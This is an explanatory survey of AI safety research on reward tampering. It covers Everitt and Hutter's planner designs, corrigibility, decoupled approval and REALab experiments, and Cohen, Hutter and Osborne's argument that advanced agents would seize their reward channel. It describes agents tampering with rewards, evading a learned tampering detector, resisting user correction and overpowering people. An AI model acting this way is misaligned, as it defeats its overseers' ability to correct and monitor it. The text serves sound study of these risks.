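The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect optimisation, and no real planner always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this assumption. They considered an agent whose decisions can fall short of the best available value by up to ε. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the agent may have lost as much as

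min( ε / γ^{t−1}, 1/(1 − γ) )

of the value that it could still have obtained from that point on. The loss can grow exponentially until nothing is left.

The reason is that the agent discounts the future. Harm that begins at step t is discounted by a factor of γ^{t−1}, so a harmful modification can lower the present value by less than ε and still eliminate all value later. For example, with γ = 0.9 the highest possible value is 10. If ε = 0.01, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and reaches 10 by step 67. With γ = 0.5 the highest possible value is 2, and the agent could lose all of it by step 9.

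Wrong beliefs are less dangerous in this model. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by up to ε per step can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. This limit doesn't grow with time, because the agent never makes a modification that is harmful according to its own slightly wrong utility function. Tětek and colleagues found similar fixed limits for agents with an inaccurate world model or the wrong discount factor.

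These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate like this. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human can correct it. Still, the 2016 theorem seems a weak guarantee for real systems, because a planner that is almost perfect at each step may not stay that way, and a realistic agent also has a reason to prevent repairs.

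### Three planning algorithms

In 2021, Everitt and Hutter worked with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna to revise their paper on reward tampering. The revised version applies the 2016 distinctions to reward programs and gives a planning algorithm for each kind of agent.

An agent that uses its current reward function at every step will change its objective whenever the function changes. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after an update, push them out to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency. A time-inconsistency-considering planner ("considering planner" below) takes into account that its later self may pursue a different objective, and a time-inconsistency-ignoring planner ("ignoring planner") doesn't. The considering planner corresponds to the realistic agent of 2016.

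**The standard planner** scores each plan by adding up the rewards its world model predicts it will receive. If the model has learned that high rewards follow tampering, the score of a plan that involves tampering includes those rewards.

**The considering planner** needs a world model that predicts both the future states and the future parameters of the reward function. It works by backward induction, which means that it solves the last decision first:

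1. For every state and every reward function that the agent might have at the last decision, the planner finds the action that this function rates highest.
2. It moves back one step. For each state, reward function and action, it predicts what will follow, given the later choices it has already worked out.
3. It scores all the resulting states with the reward function in force at the step it is now solving, and records the best action.
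4. It repeats this until it reaches the present, and takes the best action for the actual state and the current function.

At step k, the value of an action is therefore

Q(s_k, θ_k, a_k) = E[ R(S_{k+1}; θ_k) + … + R(S_m; θ_k) | s_k, θ_k, a_k, later choices ],

where the lower-case letters stand for particular states, parameters and actions. The planner uses θ_k for everything that happens after step k, but it assumes that its later selves will use their own functions when they choose.

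In the cleaning example, the edited program gives a reward of 1 for every state, so a later robot with that program would have no reason to clean. If the later robot does nothing, the edit is worth 0 to the present robot. Cleaning is worth 6, so the present robot leaves the program alone.

**The ignoring planner** only needs a world model that predicts states. It scores every possible policy with the current function,

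V^π = E[ R(S_{t+1}; θ_t) + … + R(S_m; θ_t) | s_t, π ],

and takes the first action of the best one. It plans as though it will follow this policy to the end. At the next step, it plans again with whatever reward function it then has. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea in 2016 to design agents that people can safely interrupt.

The ignoring robot also cleans straight away, but only because editing its program first would waste a step. It wrongly expects to clean the floor after the edit, so it values editing at 5 rather than 0. Suppose there are two shortest routes to the litter, and one crosses a keyboard where rolling over the keys would edit the program. The edit then takes no extra time, so the robot values both routes at 6. If it happens to take the one over the keyboard, its program will give a reward of 1 for everything from then on, and it will no longer have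 a reason to clean.

### What the diagrams imply for each planner

Everitt and Hutter claim that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function, because of the path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2.

For the considering planner, this path is gone but a longer one remains:

A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3.

The agent's current action affects its next reward function, which affects its next decision, which affects a state that the current function will score. Normally, a path through an agent's own later decision gives the agent a reason only to be better informed. But here the later decision may serve a different objective, so Everitt and Hutter treat it as another agent's decision, and the path gives the current agent a reason to control the next reward function. They claim that, under three assumptions, the only goal a considering agent may have for its reward function is to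 preserve it. A new function counts as preserving the old one if every policy that is best under the new function is also best under the old one, so doubling every reward would be acceptable.

The ignoring planner assumes that the present reward function will also guide A_2, so its diagram has no arrow from Θ_2 to A_2. No path leads from an action through a future reward function to any reward. Everitt and Hutter claim that this planner has no goal of influencing the reward function, and they need only two of the three assumptions for this claim.

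These claims follow from the diagrams, so they hold for a real agent only if the diagram matches how the agent plans. For example, a planner that uses the considering algorithm would still disregard changes to the reward program, as an ignoring planner does, if its world model failed to predict them.

### The three planners among rocks and diamonds

The 2021 paper applies these ideas, as a thought experiment, to a new version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid with two rocks and one diamond. The reward function now starts out wrong, giving +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. When the agent visits a tile that represents the user, the function changes to the one the user wants: +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. As before, the agent can flip either reward parameter by standing on that parameter's tile.

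| Planner | What happens to the reward function | What it gathers | Reward received per step | Diamonds minus rocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The agent sets both parameters to +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| Considering | The agent avoids the user and both parameter tiles | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignoring | The user corrects it | The diamond | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns show the values once the objects are in place. The ignoring planner receives the least reward but is the only one that does the task. Everitt and colleagues saw a similar result in a small experiment, where the agent that tampered received more reward but did worse at collecting diamonds.

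The considering planner does worst by the user's standard because it protects the reward function it starts with, which is wrong here. In the 2019 version of the grid, where that function is right, the same planner would gather the diamond and leave the parameters alone.

The ignoring planner succeeds partly because of the layout. It doesn't look for the user, and it first plans to gather rocks because its function rewards that. But it starts directly above the user's tile, with a wall on the side nearest the goal area, so its natural route crosses the tile. The function then changes, and the agent makes a new plan to gather the diamond. If the user had been in a far corner, the agent would probably have gathered the rocks without meeting the user.

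Everitt and Hutter define tampering in this grid as visiting the parameter tiles or walking around the user. By this definition, the considering planner also tampers, although it never touches its reward function. The designer has to decide which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which ways of changing it are legitimate, because the grid itself doesn't determine this.

### What the claims assume

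The first assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's choices. This fails if others can read it. Suppose two robots are negotiating over who will clean which room, and each can read the other's reward program. One might rewrite its program to value keeping promises, so that the other is more willing to cooperate. The assumption is necessary for both the considering and the ignoring planner, since either could gain from the effect on the other robot.

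The considering planner also needs the reward function to be uninformative, meaning that observing it doesn't help the agent predict what will happen in the world. Everitt and Hutter point out that a user's reaction to a changed function might reveal something useful. For example, a robot could alter its program slightly, see what the user changes back, and infer which rooms the user is about to need. The ignoring planner has no such reason to experiment, because it assumes that its later selves will not observe their reward functions.

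Finally, rewards must depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force. A program that gives a bonus for every software update breaks this assumption. In an example from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, an agent receives updates by radio from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own. With the bonus, even a planner that scores the future with its current reward function would have a reason to write updates.

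A penalty for changing the reward function breaks the same assumption in the other direction. Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that a realistic agent doesn't need this penalty to avoid tampering, and note that it would be hard to write one that spares useful changes. The penalty would also remove the main advantage of the ignoring planner. If the current function penalises every change to itself, a correction by the user lowers the score, so the agent has a reason to avoid the user.

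Everitt and Hutter accept that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, and suggest judging each case separately. This seems reasonable for a robot that works alone with a simple reward program. It is harder to be confident about a system that deals with many people, since they may well learn what it is rewarded for and treat it accordingly.

### Protection or correction

The choice between the two planners depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. The ignoring planner is simpler to build because it doesn't have to predict how the function will change. However, it optimises a hypothetical future in which its objective stays the same, which may limit how designers can train it. Everitt and Hutter also cite work suggesting that some learning algorithms without a world model resemble one planner or the other by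 default. Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting as well as possible from now on, may ignore time-inconsistency. Some versions of SARSA, which estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, may take it into account.

Accidents that corrupt the reward function can be especially harmful. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter compare them with accidents in which an agent breaks its sensors or arms. A broken agent usually leaves the world much as it would have been without the agent, but an agent with a corrupted objective is still fully capable and may do great damage by the standard of its original objective. An ignoring planner takes no precautions against this. The 2016 paper counted this indifference as a fault in ignorant agents, whereas the 2021 paper treats it as an advantage because it leaves users free to correct their mistakes.

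Everitt and Hutter distinguish two degrees of corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep such updates possible, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid changes that would be hard to reverse if the user objected later. The ignoring planner is weakly but not strongly corrigible, and the considering planner is neither.

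One example is an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. Its current reward function counts diamonds. The agent may understand the user well enough to predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and will then change the function. An ignoring planner makes no use of this prediction. It starts the process because its current function favors more diamonds, and it accepts the user's correction later. The agent then has the right objective, but the process keeps making diamonds.

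A considering planner would probably be worse. It can predict that, after the correction, its later self would shut down any process it still could. That would be a loss under its current reward function, so it has a reason to prefer a process that nobody can stop. The ignoring planner has no such preference and might equally choose a process with an off switch if it were just as productive.

Everitt and Hutter also describe agents that plan for corrections without resisting them. Such an agent treats the user's updates as evidence about a fixed intended reward function, which it tries to learn but cannot change. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it would go to the user as soon as possible to find out what to gather. In the diamond-making example, it could take the user's likely wishes into account before starting the process.

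This approach has its own risks. The agent never observes the intended rewards, so it can't learn from experience how the user's updates relate to them, and the designer has to specify that relationship in advance. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent may also seek information too aggressively, and Everitt and Hutter mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

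They suggest combining the two designs. The agent would learn the intended reward function from the user's updates but ignore the possibility that someone might later change the learning process itself, so it would have no reason to prevent such a change. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a process that always returns the currently installed reward function. The agent would then be an ordinary ignoring planner, which the user could correct directly.

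## What changes when the planner must learn to predict its reward?

Current-reward-function optimisation requires a reward function that the planner can apply to imagined states. Many agents lack one and instead fit a reward predictor to the rewards they receive. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter argue that planning with such a predictor does not in itself remove the incentive to tamper. Once the training data include tampered rewards, the predictor learns to forecast high rewards for tampering, and the planner favours plans that lead to more tampering.

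### The rock switch

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on which a diamond is in the goal area and −1 for each step on which a rock is there. It has time to bring only one object, which then stays in place for ten steps. It passes a switch on the way. Flipping the switch takes no extra time and changes the reward channel's output for each step with a rock from −1 to 10, while the output for each step with a diamond stays at 1.

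| What scores the plan | Bring the diamond | Flip the switch and bring the rock |
|---|---|---|
| Received reward | 10 | 100 |
| Present reward function | 10 | −10 |
| Predictor trained without tampered data | 10 | −10 if it disregards the switch, otherwise uncertain |
| Predictor trained on tampered data | 10 | 100 |

The predictor trained on tampered data gives the same scores as received reward, so the planner flips the switch. The prediction is correct because the channel will output 10. Better training would only make this prediction more reliable.

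If the training data contain no state in which the switch is flipped, the predictor has to extrapolate to such states. If its predictions depend only on the objects in the goal area, it predicts −10 for the rock, and the agent brings the diamond. If they depend on something that the switch also changes, such as a score display, it could predict 100 before the agent has ever tampered. A neural network might also make an arbitrary prediction because a flipped switch looks unlike anything in its data.

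One accident can end this protection. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent may tamper by chance while it explores, especially if each action is large, such as an instruction that a lower-level controller carries out over many steps. If the agent happens to flip the switch and then bring a rock, ten rewards of 10 go into its replay buffer.

Experience corrects most of the predictor's errors, but not this one. Everitt and Hutter describe agents that "cheat the world model" by finding plans that it wrongly rates highly. They consider this less dangerous than tampering because the plans usually fail and leave the agent ineffective. Such a plan also earns less reward than predicted, so training can reduce the error. But when the error is a high predicted reward for flipping the switch, the agent flips it and receives a high reward.

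Hiding the switch from the predictor doesn't necessarily help. A predictor that can't distinguish the two positions will forecast roughly the average reward for rocks. If a fraction f of its data about rocks comes from steps with the switch flipped, the average is

−1 × (1 − f) + 10 × f = −1 + 11f.

This exceeds 1, the reward for a diamond, when f is greater than 2/11 (about 18 per cent). The agent then brings rocks whether or not it flips the switch.

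Recent experiments suggest that agents easily find tampering actions when such actions are available. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied homeostatic rewards, which reward an agent for keeping some internal quantity near a target. When the agents had an action that tampered with this reward, they used it in all 80 runs across four settings. In two of these settings, the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 1 in one setting and 0 in the other.

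*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gave agents an intrinsic reward, a bonus generated by the agent rather than the task, then added an action that reset it without penalty. The number of runs that solved a locked-door puzzle fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. The agents also learned less well than agents trained on the task reward alone, though that comparison used different random seeds. Neither experiment was specifically about planners, so the results show how readily tampered rewards can enter the training data but not what a planner would do with them.

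### Does using present values solve the problem?

Ordinary planners might seem to meet the requirement already. A planner picks its next action with its current value function, so the values it would assign after tampering should not affect its choice.

This is correct about the timing, but the learning algorithm fitted the value function to received reward and continues to adjust it as new rewards arrive. The value function is therefore a present estimate of what the channel will deliver, whereas the present reward function in the table is a program that gives rocks −1 whatever the channel delivers.

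For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the objects stay in place for ever. The diamond is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Before any tampering, the value function might give −10 to a rock in the goal area, even with the switch flipped. A standard update replaces the value of a state with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. If the agent flips the switch by accident and leaves the rock where it is, the first two updates give

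10 + 0.9 × (−10) = 1

10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9.

The rock is already worth more than the diamond, and further updates take its value towards 100. Real algorithms usually move the value only part of the way at each update, so they would take longer. After that, a planner that uses its current value function will flip the switch on purpose.

A designer could train the predictor and the value function on clean data and then stop updating them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from data collected beforehand, may likewise leave few opportunities for tampering, but they expect real systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting. A frozen predictor also keeps its mistakes, including any that the user would like to correct.

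### Query access to the reward function

Query access lets the planner run the reward program on a state it has only imagined, so it needs no reward predictor. Everitt and Hutter point out that some model-based agents already work this way. The designer supplies the reward function, and the agent learns only the dynamics (how the world responds to its actions). Tampered rewards can't affect how the planner scores plans, because it doesn't learn from received reward.

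A planner can query its reward function only if that function exists as a program. A reward program on a nearby computer takes a definite string of bits as input, so the planner can run it on any string. Everitt and Hutter contrast this with the function that maps the world to a camera picture, which takes the world itself as input and is usually too complex for a designer to write down. If a user gives the reward by pressing a button, there is also no program to query unless the designer first trains one to imitate the user.

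The world model must also produce output that the reward program can read. If the cleaning robot's program counts litter in pictures, a world model that predicts only a compressed representation is not enough. The designer would have to convert the representation back into pictures or write a reward program that reads it directly, and the planner might exploit errors in the conversion or in the new program.

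Some descriptions of current-reward-function optimisation leave out query access. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes it as fitting a transition model and a reward function to observed data, then optimising a policy inside the two models. The imagined rollouts can't affect the real world, so they can't tamper with the learned reward function. But the agent's real actions can still corrupt the data for the next round of fitting. Such a design is only as safe as its training data, and after an accidental flip of the switch it would give the rock plan a score of 100.

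If the designer trains the reward program on people's ratings, flipping the rock switch no longer affects the scores, but influencing the ratings does. Training may go wrong even if the agent doesn't seek reward. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns from people's judgements of its answers. If the better answers tend to contain a bias, such as promotion of a brand, training can reinforce the bias along with the quality. The paper distinguishes this from reward tampering because the aim is not to maximise reward, and notes that the model needn't be aware of its training.

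### Decoupled feedback

Another remedy, called decoupling, is to collect feedback about states or actions other than the ones the agent is currently experiencing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about tampering only from rewards that it has just tampered with. Decoupling lets it get feedback about tampering while the reward channel is still intact.

Uesato and colleagues developed a version called decoupled approval. The user (or a program standing in for the user) gives each action an approval score that takes its long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise its immediate approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks for an approval score for the other, k. The learning algorithm uses that score only to make k more or less likely in future.

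The theory assumes that tampering changes every answer by the same amount. If δ(s, k) is the true approval of k in state s, the agent receives

δ(s, k) + c,

where c can depend on the state that a leads to but not on k. Suppose that pressing a button adds 100 to the recorded approval, and the user gives gathering apples 1 and pressing the button −1. An agent that always asks about the action it takes will record 99 for pressing and 1 for gathering. Now suppose that a decoupled agent presses the button on 10 per cent of steps. This adds 10, on average, to the approval of every query, so gathering gets 11 and pressing gets 9. The difference is 2, as it would be without tampering.

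Under this assumption, Uesato and colleagues proved that the average update for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, is the same as it would be with an incorruptible channel. They also proved that in a form of Q-learning, the differences between the learned values of actions converge to the true differences in approval. This requires a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without that correction, the algorithm can learn to tamper.

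The rock switch breaks the assumption because it adds 11 to the report for rocks and nothing to the report for diamonds. If the switch is flipped during a fraction p of the agent's queries about the two objects, the average answer for rocks is −1 + 11p. Rocks then score higher than diamonds when p exceeds 2/11, the same threshold as before. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own approval "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that decoupling may still work if the agent takes them rarely. They also cite an earlier result that no algorithm can learn the task if tampering can change the feedback arbitrarily. For instance, feedback from a tampered channel that always reports the same number contains no information.

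### The REALab experiments

In 2020, the same research group tested these ideas in REALab, the simulated world where the agent can move the blocks that record its feedback. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and a large apple worth 10, which was behind a door that the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to collect the small ones first.

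Kumar and colleagues describe how three types of agent behaved. An agent that learned from the recorded reward went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. An agent that imitated recorded demonstrations collected apples, although in principle it could have made imitation easier by altering the record so that the demonstrator always appeared to do the same thing. An agent that maximised immediate approval collected apples until it came close to a block, then picked up the block.

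Uesato and colleagues measured the results over 5,000 episodes. They counted an episode as involving tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, recorded reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary agent, recorded reward with a tampering penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
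| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary agent, incorruptible reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with an incorruptible reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is probably a fair estimate of how often tampering happens by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, but most of the improvement over the ordinary agent came from using approval rather than from decoupling it. An agent that maximises immediate approval has no reason to travel to the blocks to tamper later, so it tampers only when the task takes it near them. Decoupling would matter more in a task where the agent can't avoid the blocks.

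The tampering penalty relied on a neural network that Uesato and colleagues had trained to detect tampering. The network detected every tampered episode from an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Any remedy that relies on a learned judge of tampering could fail in the same way.

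The approval scores in these experiments came from a network trained on the incorruptible reward, so the agents received expert advice. A real user would have to judge actions that the agent never takes, which may be harder than judging the results of actions it has taken. Each figure averages only two training runs, although most results varied little between them.

None of these agents planned with a world model. The equivalent for a planner would be to train its reward predictor on feedback about states chosen independently of the agent's actions. That should keep most tampered data out of the training set, but these experiments didn't test it.

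### Value reinforcement learning

The remaining remedies treat reward as evidence about the goal. Everitt and Hutter proposed one of these, value reinforcement learning, in the 2016 paper that distinguished the inner reward from the received reward. The agent doesn't know the correct utility function u, so it starts with a prior C(u) that assigns a probability to each candidate. When it receives reward r in state s, it keeps only the candidates with u(s) = r.

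Inferring utility from reward doesn't help without a further restriction. After the agent receives r, every remaining candidate utility function gives the state a utility of r, so the expected utility is also r. An agent that maximises the utility it expects to infer therefore behaves exactly like one that maximises received reward.

In the rock switch example, suppose the agent is sure that diamonds are worth 1 per step, but thinks rocks are worth −1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. If it flips the switch and brings a rock, it will certainly receive 10 and conclude that rocks are worth 10. The plan therefore scores 10 per step, even though the agent now thinks rocks are unlikely to be good. This gives the agent an incentive to produce evidence for a goal that is easier to satisfy.

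Everitt and Hutter's solution uses the fact that the agent has two ways to forecast its reward:

- B(r | s) is the output of an ordinary reward predictor, which includes the effects of tampering.
- C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give state s the value r.

The agent is allowed to take an action only if the two forecasts agree in every state that could follow. With the switch flipped and a rock in the goal area, the probability of a reward of 10 is 1 under B but only 0.1 under C, so the agent is not allowed to flip the switch. It can still bring a rock without flipping the switch, but the expected reward is only 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.1 per step, so it brings the diamond instead.

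They proved that the value of every permitted action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

where the sum is over states and utility functions. Received reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

This design works better if the reward predictor has learned about tampering. If B had never learned what the switch does, its prediction might match C's, and the agent would be permitted to flip the switch. The agent would still have no incentive to do so, since the value of a permitted action depends on what the agent already believes about rocks. But if it flipped the switch by accident, it would receive a reward of 10 for a rock and rule out the true utility function. The 2016 paper avoids this problem by assuming that the agent tampers only deliberately.

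The designer must also supply a prior C that agrees with B in every state where no tampering occurs. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating C from B, using a few states in which the designer is sure that the channel is intact. They tested this in a toy model with 20 states, 7 possible rewards and 10 candidate utility functions, where two well-chosen states were enough to recover the prior. An ordinary agent always chose a state with a false maximum reward, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states that showed the true reward.

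It is unclear how well this would work with a very large set of candidates, or when the two forecasts agree only approximately. The theorem also covers only one action followed by one reward. Everitt and Hutter warn against the obvious extension, in which the agent maximises the formula at every step with its latest beliefs in place of C. The agent's objective would then change whenever it learned something, giving it a reason to avoid learning, much as the considering planner has a reason to avoid the user.

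### Direct Bayesian learning

The unrestricted value learner goes wrong because it predicts rewards with one distribution and interprets them with another. Direct Bayesian learning, the approach in which the agent treats the user's updates as evidence about a fixed intended reward function, uses a single distribution for both. In Everitt and Hutter's notation, θ* is the intended reward function and the agent's beliefs follow Bayes' rule:

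P(θ* | data) ∝ P(θ*) × P(data | θ*).

The first factor on the right is the prior, and the second is the likelihood, which describes what data the user would provide if θ* were the intended function, given the states and the agent's actions. The planner scores an imagined future by the intended reward it would expect after learning from everything in that future. Everitt and Hutter warn against programming the agent to make a best guess of the intended function from past data and apply it to every imagined future, because the agent would then be an ignoring planner, which assigns no value to going to the user to learn more.

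The rock switch shows how much depends on the likelihood. Suppose the agent has the same prior as before and treats the channel's reports as data. If its likelihood correctly models a flipped switch as always producing a report of 10 for a rock, the agent learns nothing from that report. The probability that rocks are worth 10 stays at 0.1, and bringing one is still worth 0.1 per step.

If the likelihood instead treats every report as 99 per cent reliable, a report of 10 raises that probability to

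(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92,

and a rock now appears to be worth about 9.1 per step. The agent would not flip the switch to bring this about, because it can't expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a direction it has chosen in advance. But after an accidental flip, it would start gathering rocks.

The designer therefore has to get the likelihood right in advance. One proposal, from work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is to assume that the user pursues the intended goal more or less rationally, so that better actions are more probable. Everitt and Hutter point out that this assumption doesn't describe tampered data, which may look nothing like what a rational user would do. According to the 2016 paper, a similar design with a single joint distribution should solve the problem directly, but specifying how tampering changes the reward may be too hard in most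 cases.

Even with a correct likelihood, the safety claim depends on the considering planner's three assumptions, made about the user's data instead of the reward function. Under these assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function.

### Counterfactual reward functions

A counterfactual agent asks what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed "safe" policy from the start, and uses that function to score the futures it can actually bring about. Everitt and Hutter describe the procedure for each candidate plan:

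1. Predict the states and the changes to the reward function that the plan would lead to.
2. Use the full history to infer what the user intends.
3. Predict how the reward function would have changed under the safe policy.
4. Score the states from the first step with the reward function from the third.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user responds can predict that this policy would have led to a reward function that favours diamonds, so it can start gathering them without visiting the user. If the safe policy never touches the rock switch, it leads to a reward function that gives rocks −1, so the tampering plan scores −10.

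The designer has to choose a safe policy that has little influence on the user. The agent must also learn how the reward function changes, and the same causes must operate in the actual and the imagined history. The agent can then learn these changes from experience, so the designer doesn't have to write a likelihood by hand. But Everitt and Hutter's pseudocode still starts with a probability distribution over intended reward functions, so the method still needs a prior.

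The main drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose the cleaning robot knocks over a vase and the user adds a penalty for broken objects. If the safe policy was to stand still, the vase would have survived and the user would not have added the penalty, so the robot may leave the penalty out of its scores. Direct learning might handle this case better because it could treat the new penalty as evidence of what the user wanted all along. In their 2019 version, Everitt and Hutter suggest running both designs alongside an ignoring planner and letting the three vote on plans or veto each other's proposals.

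## Would a planner that has never tampered come to aim at the reward signal?

A planner that has learned from tampered rewards will tend to tamper again. A planner whose reward channel has always been intact has no such experience, so its behaviour depends on how it extrapolates. Some researchers argue that a capable agent would suspect that it could get more reward by controlling the channel, and would test this. Others think that training may already have given it aims that have little to do with the reward signal. The question matters mainly for agents that have to learn what earns reward, since a planner with query access to its reward program can run the program instead.

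### Two explanations for the same rewards

Suppose the cleaning robot has to work out what its reward depends on. It has received high rewards when the floor was clean and low rewards when it wasn't. But whenever the floor was clean, the camera picture also showed a clean floor, and a high number also appeared in memory. Any of these could explain the rewards, and the explanations disagree only about situations that the robot has never met:

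| What the reward follows | Clean floor, channel intact | Dirty floor, photograph of a clean floor over the lens | Dirty floor, high number written into memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litter on the floor | High | Low | Low |
| Litter in the picture | High | High | Low |
| Number in memory | High | High | High |

The received reward would actually be high in all three situations, so only the last explanation is always right.

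Call the idea that reward follows the state of the floor the outcome hypothesis, and the idea that it follows something inside the channel the signal hypothesis. While the channel is intact, both give the robot's data the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds where they started:

P(signal | data) / P(outcome | data) = P(signal) / P(outcome).

A million such records don't help the robot choose between the hypotheses any more than a hundred do. Its choice depends on which hypothesis it found more plausible at the start or, in a neural network, on biases in the architecture and the training method. An accident could also show the robot that the outcome hypothesis is false, without any tampering. If a leaf sticks to the lens and hides the litter, the reward rises while the floor is still dirty.

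### Why an advanced agent might test the channel

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made the case for testing in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen explains it in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is never wrong, so the designer has already solved the problem of measuring the right thing, and any remaining problem comes from the channel between the box and the agent.

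The agent can explain its rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, and they correspond to the outcome and signal hypotheses. His argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth more than it costs.
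3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs little.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward, even if people resist.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen supports the first assumption with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game guessing what earns points and checking its guesses. He expects difficult and economically valuable work to require the same skill.

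The first four assumptions lead the agent to test what determines its reward, for example by putting a piece of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the distal model is false. The best plan is then to keep a high number in front of the camera for as long as possible.

Under the last two assumptions, this leads to a conflict with people. The agent gains from every small reduction in the risk that someone will remove the paper or switch it off. Cohen gives the example of a defence against comets. The agent could use all the energy it could get, including energy that people need to grow food. In an article that The Decoder carried, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

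Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would cause a smaller version of this disaster. If the agent can't protect itself, people will shut it down as soon as it does anything that looks bad, so visible tampering would be a poor way to earn reward in the long term. When an interviewer suggests that an agent would find it easier to hack its own memory than to take over the world, Cohen replies that an agent that only hacked its memory would still expect people to intervene.

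### What one test is worth

A numerical example illustrates the second assumption. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left, earns 0.8 per step from honest work, and assigns a probability of 0.1 to the signal hypothesis. Controlling the signal earns 1 per step if that hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false.

Taking control at once and keeping it is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, while honest work is worth 800. An agent that had to commit itself for good would need a credence above 0.8 before it tampered, much as in the delusion-box argument. But this agent can take control for a single step, look at its reward, and then decide what to do with the other 999:

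Expected cost of the test = 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.7

Expected gain from the test = 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) × 999 ≈ 20

The agent therefore runs the test even though it thinks the signal hypothesis is probably false. Nine times out of ten, it loses 0.8 and goes back to work. Otherwise it gains about 0.2 on every later step.

More generally, let p be the credence, r the reward per step from honest work, and N the number of steps left. A test is worthwhile if

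p > r / (1 + (N − 1)(1 − r)).

With r = 0.8, the threshold is about 29 per cent for 10 steps, 0.4 per cent for 1,000 steps and 0.0004 per cent for a million. An agent that plans far enough ahead will test ideas it considers very unlikely.

In the 1,000-step case, a 2.4 per cent risk that someone switches the agent off after the test would cancel the gain from testing. Cohen's fourth assumption therefore also requires tests with little risk of shutdown, which he thinks a brilliant agent could usually find.

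### Ways in which the assumptions could fail

Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program. The idea that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the idea that a computer on some planet simulates a chess game and issues rewards. If the program assigned the more complicated idea a probability of one in a billion, the gain from a test in the example above would be about 0.0000002. The program also has no obvious way to run a test, since it can only move chess pieces. But an agent that works with computers and cameras needs a detailed model of them anyway, so the idea that reward comes from the camera adds little complexity.

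One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent the difference by sometimes putting paper in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as invalid. If the trainer marks them by pressing a button, the agent can adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. This model still fits all the data. Cohen thinks that many such complications might eventually make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and would like people to investigate the idea.

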